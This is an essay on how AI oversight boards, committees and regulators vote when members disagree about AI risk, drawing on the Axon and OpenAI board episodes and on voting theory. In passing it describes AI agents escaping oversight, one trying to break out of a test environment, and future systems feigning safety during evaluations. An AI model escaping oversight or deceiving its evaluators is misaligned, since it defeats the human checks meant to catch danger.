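# Decision rules for AI oversight bodies whose members disagree about AI risk

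## AI oversight bodies and the disagreement inside them

An AI oversight body is a board, trust, committee, panel or agency that can approve, halt, review or advise on what an AI developer does. Some are part of companies and others are part of governments. Each body's decision rules set how many votes a decision needs, how members discuss a question before voting, and what happens in a tie. These rules matter much more when members disagree about AI risk, with some believing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and others thinking the danger is remote or imaginary. A body divided in this way can become unable to make decisions, or one side can use the rules to take control of it.

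### Two boards that came apart

Google set up an external AI council in 2019 and closed it nine days later. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, by Kent Walker (2019), the company's president of global affairs, named eight outside members on 26 March. They were to meet four times that year to advise on hard cases such as facial recognition. Walker wanted a range of perspectives, and the members included a philosopher of digital ethics and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on 30 March. Staff then petitioned for James's removal over her comments on transgender people and immigration. *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that thousands of employees circulated the petition, while TIME reported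 hundreds of signatures. Walker's announcement included no procedure for challenging or replacing a member, so the dispute went straight to the company, which ended the council on 4 April.

In 2021 Axon, the maker of the Taser stun weapon, told its AI ethics board about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police could use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board, reports in *Project ION Key Takeaways* that the majority took into account the safeguards Axon offered. They doubted, among other things, that police agencies enforce their own policies or hold those who break them to account.

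On 2 June, about a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a very different plan, to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance and link them to live surveillance cameras. Axon had not asked the board about this plan. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day, as MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In January 2023 the Policing Project (2023) described Axon as still pushing for weaponised drones, and the company later bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

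Eight members had voted against the pilot but nine resigned, so at least one supporter of the pilot left too. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They resigned because Axon rushed ahead without the consultation it had promised, not because the board was split over drones.

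### Which bodies can bind a developer

The board of directors is the most powerful body inside a company because it can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in 2023. A trust can have similar power indirectly if it holds shares that carry the right to elect directors, as at Anthropic. Internal safety committees are weaker. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for instance, recommends whether a model should go ahead, and senior management can usually disband such a committee at will.

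External ethics boards mostly advise. *How to design an AI ethics board*, an April 2023 preprint by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, found only one whose decisions bound the company, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. The preprint notes that even a contract has limits, because a company that breaks it faces a contractual penalty but can't be forced to comply. Expert panels, such as the science advisers President Trump has commissioned to report on AI risks, have even less power, because nothing obliges a developer to act on what they write.

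Public evaluators test models for governments. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests advanced models for safety and capability, but companies' safety commitments to the administration are voluntary.

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would change that. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in who tests and in how much the government must do before it can stop anything:

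- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. Emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, though most of the other measures would wait 18 months.
- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
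- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). None of these bills is law.

The SAFE AI Act would give blocking power to one official, the Commerce Secretary. This avoids ties, which is an advantage in an emergency, but nobody inside the process could outvote the Secretary. The president appoints the Secretary and can also dismiss them.

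### Why this disagreement is hard to bargain over

Many boards contain members with opposed interests. Investors want a higher dividend and employees want higher wages, and the two can meet in the middle because each knows what the other is giving up. Members who disagree about AI risk may want exactly the same thing, a future in which nobody gets hurt and people enjoy the benefits, and still vote against each other every time. (Interests do creep in. A company that pays a board's members has some leverage over what they conclude.)

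Members of AI oversight bodies disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and even experts' estimates vary widely. They also disagree about what counts as evidence, which is harder to resolve because more testing may not bring their views closer. Suppose a company's monitors catch an AI agent trying to break out of its test environment, and two board members have to judge whether the company's controls are inadequate. Before the incident, both put the probability that they are at 20%. The first member thinks weak controls let agents get that far, and puts the chance of such an incident at 60% if controls are inadequate and 20% if they are adequate. The second thinks good monitoring reveals attempts, and puts the same chances at 30% and 60%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the first member's estimate rises to about 43% and the second's falls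 to about 11%.

If no incident comes to light, the formula still requires both members to change their estimates. The first member's should fall to about 11%, and the second's should rise to about 30%, because by the second member's own account good monitors would probably have caught something. A member who treats both an incident and its absence as confirmation is no longer responding to evidence.

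The last difference is over the burden of proof. Two members can agree on every estimate and still disagree on the decision if one thinks the developer must show that a model is safe and the other thinks objectors must show that it is dangerous. They will then reach opposite conclusions when results are inconclusive, as they often are.

The case for stopping starts from what has already gone wrong. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and concluded that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They also argued that voluntary openness reaches only as far as companies allow. The argument is stronger if tests are unreliable,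 and Schuett and co-authors note that future systems may be able to deceive their operators and pretend to be safe during a test, so a clean result may be worth little. A catastrophe of this kind also allows no second attempt. On that reasoning, even a modest probability justifies a halt, and the developer should have to prove that a system is safe. The weakness of this reasoning is that it has no obvious limit, because a large enough imagined loss will outweigh any benefit, however small the probability.

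People who fear overcaution reply that refusals also have victims, who are harder to identify. Nobody can name the patient whom a delayed drug would have saved, or the hospital network that a better model would have secured before an attack. Axon's pilot is a rare case where the harm from a refusal was easy to picture, since the drone was meant for moments when an officer would otherwise shoot. This camp adds that a halt binds only the developers who obey it, and that an agency able to stop any model holds a dangerous amount of power itself. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to forbid a system, because no developer can prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, took a milder position in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying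 that regulation has to keep pace with the technology "without undermining American innovation". The usual answer to those who fear overcaution is that a delayed release can still happen next year, whereas a catastrophe cannot be undone, but next year is too late for a patient who would have been saved without the delay.

Some members fit neither camp. They worry about harms that people can already observe, such as police misuse of new tools or surveillance that falls mostly on minority neighbourhoods. These harms were the Axon majority's reasons. Such a member may vote with the cautious side on a surveillance product but against it on a proposal to spend the safety budget on hypothetical disasters. A body with enough such members may have no fixed majority.

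### Default outcomes, deadlock and capture

In a body's rules, the counterpart to the burden of proof is the default outcome, which is what happens if the body adopts no decision. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval stays unreleased. Where a regulator can only block releases, a model is released unless the regulator acts. The default therefore places the burden on one side even if members never settle where it belongs.

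Deadlock occurs when no option can get the votes the rules require, so the default outcome stands. For example, if a six-member safety committee needs four votes to stop a release and splits three against three, the release goes ahead. The three members who favoured release get what they wanted without a majority, so they have little reason to compromise next time.

A capture-like move is a sudden, lawful use of the rules that gives one bloc lasting control of a body or its membership. A bloc is a group of members who vote together because they share a view of the underlying question. For example, a nine-member panel might fill its own vacancies by majority vote and be able to rewrite its charter with a two-thirds majority, or six votes. One bloc leads five to four. If two members of the smaller bloc finish their terms in the same month, the larger bloc can fill both seats with allies. It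 then has seven votes and can immediately rewrite the charter without breaking any rule.

Outsiders can also capture a body, whether the company it oversees or the government that houses it, and voting rules do little to prevent this. Google could dissolve its council and Axon could ignore its board, whatever majority either body required. CAISSI raises the same concern in government. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried an Associated Press investigation. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

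Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to suit the industry. Others expect the move to raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget, which is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The claim about the reporting line rests on anonymous accounts, but the centre has other weaknesses that do not depend on those accounts. It has no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months. It has also stopped publishing its research, which may matter most, because outsiders who cannot read the findings cannot tell whether anyone has altered them. Preventing this kind of capture requires secure funding, fixed terms and a right to publish.

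### What researchers know about voting on AI ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues studied how an AI ethics board should work, a subject they call understudied. They expect nearly all such boards to vote, and they list eleven choices a founder has to make, including the majority required, the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part), abstentions, proxy votes and who may call a meeting. They give three options for the majority: more than half the votes, a higher share (such as 67% or unanimity), or more votes than any rival proposal.

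Schuett and colleagues then assess all eleven choices in a single short paragraph. They mainly warn that a majority or quorum set too high could bias a board towards inaction. They are right, but the effect depends on the default outcome. If a company may release a model unless its board objects, inaction lets the release go ahead. They add that a board which can meet only when the company asks will be useless in an emergency. Their examples of voting rules in force come almost entirely from Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts and has never had to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. None of the eleven choices concerns ties, and the paper does not cover members who vote as a bloc.

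Two of the rules they discuss can favor one bloc when a board is divided. They suggest that a board will be more independent if it appoints its own later members. This protects the board well against the company, but it is also the power that the larger bloc used in the panel of nine. They also note that a board may count its majority among the members present, as Meta's does. On a board of ten with seven present, four votes are then enough, so a bloc of four can carry a decision that the other six oppose if three of those six are absent.

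## What a voting threshold does when members vote in blocs

A voting threshold sets how many members can pass a decision and how many can block one. On a body of *n* members where a decision needs *k* votes, any *n* − *k* + 1 members form a blocking minority, because the rest can supply only *k* − 1 votes. The same applies to weighted votes. The International Monetary Fund needs 85% of its votes to amend its rules, so a country with more than 15% can block an amendment alone. Only the United States has that many, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note whose author calls it rough.

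### One committee under four thresholds

A hypothetical safety committee of seven must approve each new model before release. Three members, the cautious bloc, fear a catastrophe and vote together against release. Three others, the permissive bloc, think the danger is remote and vote together in favour. The seventh is undecided. Then a cautious member's term ends, and a new member who joins the permissive bloc takes the seat.

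| Votes needed | Blocking minority | Before the change (3 cautious, 3 permissive, 1 undecided) | After the change (2 cautious, 4 permissive, 1 undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | The undecided member decides | The permissive bloc decides alone |
| 5 | 3 | Either bloc can block | The permissive bloc decides if the undecided member agrees |
| 6 | 2 | Any two members can block | The two cautious members can still block |
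| 7 | 1 | Any member can block | Any member can block |

With a threshold of four, the undecided member settles every dispute, and both sides will court that person. If the rules count only votes cast, an abstention leaves a 3–3 tie, and the committee needs something like a casting vote. With a threshold of five, at least one member has to cross from one bloc to the other, because the undecided member's vote brings either bloc to only four.

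The new appointment matters most when the threshold is four. Policy then flips without anyone changing their mind, and one more appointment could undo it, so each vacancy is contested. Staggered terms slow these reversals but don't prevent them. At five, policy flips only if the undecided member goes along, and at six or seven it doesn't flip.

A high threshold protects the smaller bloc only if it also applies to changes to the rules. If four votes can amend the charter, the four permissive members can lower the threshold for releases from six to four and immediately approve the model. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) describes work by Barberà and Jackson on constitutions that set one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barberà and Jackson call a rule self-stable if no group large enough to replace it would prefer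 a different one.

Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulated a similar problem on a larger scale. Their parliament had 1,000 members, divided between two parties and a varying number of independents chosen by lot. Party members always backed their own party's proposals and judged the rest by a shared party standard, while each independent applied a personal one. The researchers scored each parliament by multiplying the share of proposals it passed by their average benefit to society.

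In one scenario, the larger party held 55% of the party seats. Under a simple majority, it could no longer pass proposals alone once there were about 90 independents. The score given by the researchers' formula peaked at about 160 independents, where the party could just reach a majority with the help of the quarter of independents who back a typical proposal. Under a two-thirds threshold, the smaller party could block proposals on its own from the start, and the peak disappeared. With more than about 440 independents, almost nothing passed. Higher thresholds did at least as well as a simple majority only when one party was dominant.

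The simulation supports the arithmetic of the seven-member committee, but its score is a poor guide for AI oversight. A rejected proposal scores zero, which assumes that doing nothing does no harm. The model also assumes everyone perceives a proposal's social benefit the same way. Members who disagree about AI risk would dispute both assumptions.

### "Approve the release" and "halt the release"

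Suppose the original committee, with three members in each bloc and one undecided, needs five of seven votes to pass a motion. If the undecided member sides with the cautious bloc, four members oppose a release and three support it. A motion to approve the release gets three votes and fails, so the model stays unreleased. A motion to halt the release gets four votes and also fails, so the model is released.

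If the undecided member instead sides with the permissive bloc, "approve" gets four votes and fails, so the model stays unreleased. "Halt" gets three votes and also fails, so the model is released. The undecided member's vote doesn't change either result. Whoever chose the wording decided the outcome, because the wording determines what happens when a motion fails. With a threshold of four, the undecided member's vote would decide the outcome under either wording.

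Schmitz and Tröger recount Kenneth May's 1952 proof that simple majority is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds when a voter switches sides. A supermajority rule does not treat both options alike. On a committee where everyone knows which default each bloc prefers, it effectively gives one bloc more power than the other, even though every member has one vote.

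The political scientist George Tsebelis extended the idea from votes to whole political systems in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group whose agreement a change requires. Tsebelis argued that the status quo becomes harder to change as veto players multiply, as their views move further apart and as the groups among them become more united. A new veto player whose views lie between those of the others doesn't make change harder. At five of seven, both blocs are veto players, but they could still agree on many decisions if their views were close. Tsebelis also expected officials and judges to gain power when lawmakers can't agree to overrule their reading of the existing rules. In an AI company, those officials might be the staff who decide whether an updated model counts as a new release.

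A bloc with a veto may defend a default it dislikes. The cautious members might think a narrow medical model is harmless and still refuse to exempt it from review, because they expect a request for a wider exemption next month. A default's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose a charter exempts models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. As training becomes more efficient, the exemption covers increasingly capable models, and under a five-of-seven rule the permissive bloc can block any attempt to tighten it.

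### Few votes to pause, many to resume

Someone who thinks a wrongly released model does more damage than a wrongly delayed one may want pausing to be easy and resuming to be hard. In *Submajority Rules*, Vermeule (2005) studies rules that let fewer than half the members change the status quo. In the US Congress, for example, one fifth of the members present in either house can force a roll-call vote, which puts the majority's votes on the record but doesn't let the minority determine the result. A minority's power to pause a model is much stronger, because the pause takes effect whether or not the majority agrees.

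Suppose three of seven votes can pause a release and five can resume it. The three members of the cautious bloc can then pause any model on their own and keep it paused as long as they like, because the other four members are too few to resume it. The effect is the same as requiring five votes to approve every release. If resuming takes only four votes, the undecided member can end the pause, but the cautious bloc can call another the next day unless the rules forbid it.

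An asymmetric rule makes sense when the possible harm is irreversible and a short delay matters little. But some delays can do serious harm, for example when the new version fixes a security flaw in the one people are already using. Members could also use a pause as leverage, especially when a delay would hurt the company badly. Three of them could threaten to hold up a product they consider harmless until the company gives them a larger safety budget or a say in the next appointment.

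An expiry date removes much of this leverage. The three members might be able to pause a release for 30 days, after which it goes ahead unless four members vote to extend the pause. A second pause might require new evidence. That would give the three members time for an investigation without letting them block the release indefinitely. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once had a similar rule. Forethought reports that important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States needed some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without Europe, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not stop it.

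### The costs of deciding and of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of how high a threshold should be. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagine a person choosing a rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. That person can expect some harm from decisions that others make against their interests. The expected harm falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would harm them.

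The person also faces the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the threshold, steeply so near unanimity. When a proposal needs only some of the members, the others can ignore anyone who asks too much and look for a vote elsewhere. When it needs everyone, each member can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. It will be high for decisions that could take away people's property or basic rights and lower for routine ones. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason to treat simple majority as special.

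A committee could require few votes to order more tests and many to approve a system that might do catastrophic harm. But unanimity protects everyone only if the default outcome harms nobody. If a model is released unless all seven members vote to halt it, any one permissive member can ensure its release, and a cautious member's veto is useless because it can only block a halt.

The theory also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance where a sharp division creates predictable coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage when the rules are written. They add that such a division matters less if people move between groups. On a committee with settled blocs, every member can work out which threshold helps them, so it makes sense to fix the rules before appointing the members.

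The political scientist Douglas Rae concluded that simple majority gives a typical member the smallest chance of losing, which means supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, assuming that members vote independently and don't know their future preferences. If each of the seven members is equally likely to vote either way, a member loses about 34% of the time when a motion needs four votes to pass. That rises to 38% at five votes, 45% at six and 49% at seven.

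The argument can still hold when members vote in blocs, even though blocs violate its independence assumption. Schmitz and Tröger point out that the result holds for correlated votes if every member loses as much from an unwanted change as from an unwanted refusal. If those losses are unequal, any threshold may be the best one.

Suppose an unwanted release harms a member *r* times as much as an unwanted refusal. If five members vote for release and two against, refusing does five units of harm and releasing does 2*r*, so releasing is better as long as *r* is below 2.5. If four vote for and three against, releasing is better only if *r* is below about 1.3. A threshold of five therefore suits values of *r* between 1.3 and 2.5, a threshold of six suits values between 2.5 and 6, and unanimity suits anything higher. If *r* is below 0.75, three votes should be enough to release a model.

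The formula can't settle the blocs' dispute over the threshold because they disagree about its input, *r*. The cautious bloc believes *r* is enormous, and the permissive bloc may think it is less than one. The formula does let each side see what the other's preferred rule implies. An average can also hide who loses. If the undecided member leans one way for years, the same three people lose nearly every vote. Concurrent majorities, which require support inside each camp, are meant to prevent this.

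In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, Kwiek (2012) modelled a committee that keeps voting until one of two options reaches the threshold, with each delay hurting its members. The median member gets their way under simple majority, but a supermajority rule shifts power towards members with more extreme views. This shift may be larger on an AI committee, because delay doesn't hurt everyone. The cautious bloc has no reason to hurry if models stay unreleased while the committee argues.

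### Whether the majority gets it right

A rule that satisfies the most members may still produce the wrong answer. The Marquis de Condorcet addressed this problem in 1785 with his jury theorem, which concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. Seven independent members who are each right 60% of the time will reach the correct answer about 71% of the time.

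Blocs take away most of that gain. If the three members of each bloc always vote alike, the committee has only three separate judgements, and its accuracy falls to about 65%. If the two blocs also oppose each other every time, their votes cancel out and the undecided member decides alone, so accuracy falls to 60%, the same as one person's.

Members can vote in blocs without copying one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes become correlated whenever voters share evidence, concepts or methods, and a secret ballot doesn't remove the correlation. AI oversight bodies are especially prone to this correlation because their members usually all read the same test results. If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, the results will mislead all seven members.

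Mathematicians can restore independence by considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the evidence in some of those cases is misleading, so each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and enlarging the committee makes the wrong answer more likely. Adding members who draw on different evidence is therefore a better way to improve a committee's accuracy than adding allies of the existing blocs.

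Requiring unanimity can lead to more such mistakes, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998. Suppose all seven members must approve a release. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and before testing they think the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A member who gets a worrying result can affect the decision only if the other six approve. If those six are voting according to their own tests, there are six good results and one bad one, and the odds that the model is safe are about 69 to 1. The member therefore approves the release without disclosing the worrying result.

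If everyone reasoned this way all the time, approvals would carry no information, so in the model members with worrying results approve only some of the time. Even so, Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that when a jury must be unanimous, the risk of convicting an innocent person doesn't disappear however large the jury becomes. Under lower thresholds, errors shrink towards zero as the jury grows. Other researchers have since tested this in jury experiments. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (2002), Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved a related result. When people with the same aims vote under a qualified majority rule, it is rational for them to vote according to their own information only if no other qualified majority rule would serve the group better.

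In *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, Bond and Eraslan (2007) found that the case against unanimity depends on the proposal being fixed in advance. In practice, a developer can revise its proposal, and if it needs all seven votes, it has a reason to offer stronger safeguards.

The argument also works differently in a committee with firm blocs. At a threshold of four, the undecided member knows that the others will split three against three whatever their tests show. Because the split carries no information, the undecided member may as well vote on their own judgement. At a threshold of seven, the undecided member's vote matters only if all three cautious members vote for the release, which would be very strong evidence that it is safe. But this will rarely happen because the cautious bloc will usually block the release. Under unanimity, deadlock is therefore a bigger danger to a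 polarised committee than hidden information is.

One possible remedy for hidden information is a straw poll before the real vote. According to *Committee decisions*, an economics paper on strategic voting, members with extreme preferences or initial beliefs may have a reason to conceal what they know in such a poll. A divided AI committee is likely to have such members. The paper also shows that adding a small random element to majority rule can give members a reason to vote honestly, though a company would struggle to explain why chance had played a part in releasing a dangerous model.

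### Three options and the power of the chair

Most real decisions offer more than two options. Suppose the committee can release a model to everyone, release it only to selected partners, or halt it. The permissive bloc prefers them in that order. The cautious bloc prefers to halt the model. It ranks the partner release last because it thinks a few firms would then use a powerful model that outsiders can't examine. The undecided member likes the partner release best and the full release least.

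In two-way votes, full release beats partner release 6–1, partner release beats a halt 4–3, and a halt beats full release 4–3. Every option loses to another. This voting cycle means that simple majority gives the committee no stable answer.

A threshold of five votes makes the cycle impossible. A cycle would need five votes for each of its three steps, or 15 in total. Each member's ranking can agree with at most two of the steps, so the seven members can cast at most 14 votes for them. But in this example no option can get five votes against a halt or against a full release, so whichever of those is the default stays in place.

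Caplin and Nalebuff's *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) generalises their 1988 result. It gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the policy that the average voter likes best, even with many options and many issues. Roughly speaking, a large electorate meets these conditions if its members' preferred policies form a single cluster that thins out towards the edges.

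The guarantee can fail in a polarised body, which has two or more clusters. For example, nine members might form three equal camps, one worried about catastrophe, one about overcaution and one about harms people can already observe. If the camps' preferred policies are the corners of a triangle, with a compromise in the centre, any two camps can agree on a policy closer to both of them than the compromise is. Together they have six votes of nine, or 67%, so they can defeat the compromise even under the 64% rule. Another pair can then defeat whatever replaces it.

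When majorities cycle, the person who sets the order of votes can control the result. On the committee of seven, with a threshold of four, a chair who wants full release can first hold a vote between a halt and partner release. Partner release wins 4–3 and then loses to full release 6–1. A chair who wants a halt can start with a vote between the two kinds of release. Full release wins that vote and then loses to a halt.

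Members who think ahead can defeat a particular voting order. In the first example, the undecided member can see that partner release will lose the final vote and vote for a halt instead. But the chair can respond by putting full release against a halt first and saving partner release for last. If the halt wins the first vote, partner release will beat it in the second. The cautious bloc likes partner release least, so it has to vote for full release in the first vote.

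In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), Ali, Bernheim and colleagues trace how economists' view of the agenda setter's power has changed. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda setter can often reach any outcome if members vote without thinking ahead. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that members who do think ahead can limit the agenda setter, but they assumed that the setter announces every proposal in advance.

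In a model by Ali and colleagues, the setter chooses each new proposal after seeing the previous vote. They prove that, with enough rounds, the setter's favourite policy wins even if every member thinks ahead. This holds whenever every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Each proposal passes because a majority prefers what it leads to over what would follow if they rejected it.

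A supermajority rule doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the setter can add side benefits to a proposal, the result holds under any threshold that gives no individual a veto. It doesn't extend as easily to a committee with disciplined blocs, because when a proposal needs five of seven votes, three members who always vote together have the equivalent of an individual veto. Bloc voting therefore makes deadlock more likely but also gives some protection against a manipulative chair.

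The agenda setter's power is usually weaker when a dispute concerns only one or two issues. A chair can get around this by bundling issues, such as a model's release, the safety budget and the date of the next review. Deadlines also help the setter, because open-ended negotiation gives members a chance to reconsider. A company that announces a launch date before consulting its committee may gain this advantage unintentionally.

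Whoever controls the agenda can also keep a question off it. No threshold could have helped Axon's ethics board stop the plan for Taser drones in schools, because the company never put that plan to a vote. A charter can reduce this control by letting any three members propose a motion, requiring separate votes on separate subjects, and fixing in advance whether the committee votes to approve a release or to halt one.

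## OpenAI's board: a narrow majority removes a chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, the smallest possible majority, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They also removed him and the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board. Four days later the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors gave up their seats.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to pay for its research and left the nonprofit's board in control. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, held stakes in the business, but Fortune (2023) reported that the stakes gave investors no formal influence and that the chief executive's firing surprised them. The board was a mission guardian, a body that can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose.

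### Five days in November

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left that year, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, and nobody replaced them. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal, list the six who remained. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside it.

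Sutskever told Altman of his removal on a video call while Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Brockman wasn't at the meeting and later wrote that nobody had told him about it, Fortune (2023) reported. The board's public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but no examples.

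Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and quickly began working to bring Altman back. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he had been removed.

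On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Altman came back as chief executive without a board seat and regained one in March 2024.

### What the bylaws required

OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 only partly support the claim, made in some accounts of the firing, that a majority of directors could act without a meeting and without telling the others. The bylaws, which California holds as part of OpenAI's charity registration (*Initial Registration Form*, 2017), gave the same people two roles. They ran the organisation as directors and were also its "members", roughly equivalent to a company's shareholders. Only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws.

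Each role had its own removal procedure. Members could remove a director, with or without cause, by signing a document, without holding a meeting or warning anyone. They needed as many signatures as the votes required at a meeting with everyone present, so four of six were enough.

The board decided whether to dismiss the chief executive, and it normally had to meet to do so. Any two directors could call a meeting, but every director had to receive 48 hours' notice by phone or electronic message. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could decide. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing, which on 17 November would have included Altman and Brockman.

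The order of the two steps therefore mattered. If the four first signed a document removing Altman and Brockman as directors, they became the entire board. Their signatures were then unanimous, so they could dismiss the chief executive at once. If they started with the dismissal, they needed a meeting, and Brockman's account suggests that at least one director had no notice of it. It is unclear from public accounts which order they followed.

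The 2016 bylaws are an uncertain guide. They allowed at most seven directors, but according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, the board had eight by 2019, so the members had probably amended the bylaws before 2023. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation also states that the organisation has no members, which contradicts the bylaws and casts some doubt on removal by signature.

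If the 2016 procedure was still in force, any four directors could expel the other two without warning and choose their replacements. The board had three company insiders and three outsiders, so either group needed one vote from the other to do this. Press reports described a dispute that autumn over whether Toner should keep her seat, and a director who expected the other side to find a fourth vote had good reason to act first.

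Sutskever was the board member who switched sides. He testified under oath that he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### Other thresholds and a fuller board

A two-thirds rule would not have changed the outcome, because four of six is exactly two thirds. A three-quarters rule would have required five votes and kept Altman in office. But if the rules had also barred Altman from voting on his own dismissal, the same four directors would have been four of five eligible voters, or 80%, and would have met the three-quarters threshold.

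The four votes that removed Altman would have been one short of a majority on the earlier board of nine. He might still have been removed, since one of the three members who had left could have cast the fifth vote. Zilis, one of those three, had "major concerns" that the company released ChatGPT without telling the board in advance, according to live coverage of the Musk trial by Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis also testified that the entire board had objected.

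A fuller board might also have helped by adding business experience. One venture capitalist complained, in the report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that after Hoffman left, the board lacked the business leaders a company of that importance needed. A director with that background might have asked before the vote how Microsoft and the staff would respond.

Filling the board's empty seats was hard for the same reason that the vote to fire Altman was close. With all six directors present, electing a new one took four votes, so any three could block a candidate. A board split three to three can't easily fill its vacancies, and if another director leaves, the opposing side has a majority.

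### Was safety the reason?

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

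WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. But it also found that they had rushed, giving key stakeholders no advance notice, making no full inquiry and never letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the removal to ease the company's management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not require removal.

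The review has an obvious weakness because the successor board, which commissioned it, was created by the deal that brought Altman back. The public has seen only a summary.

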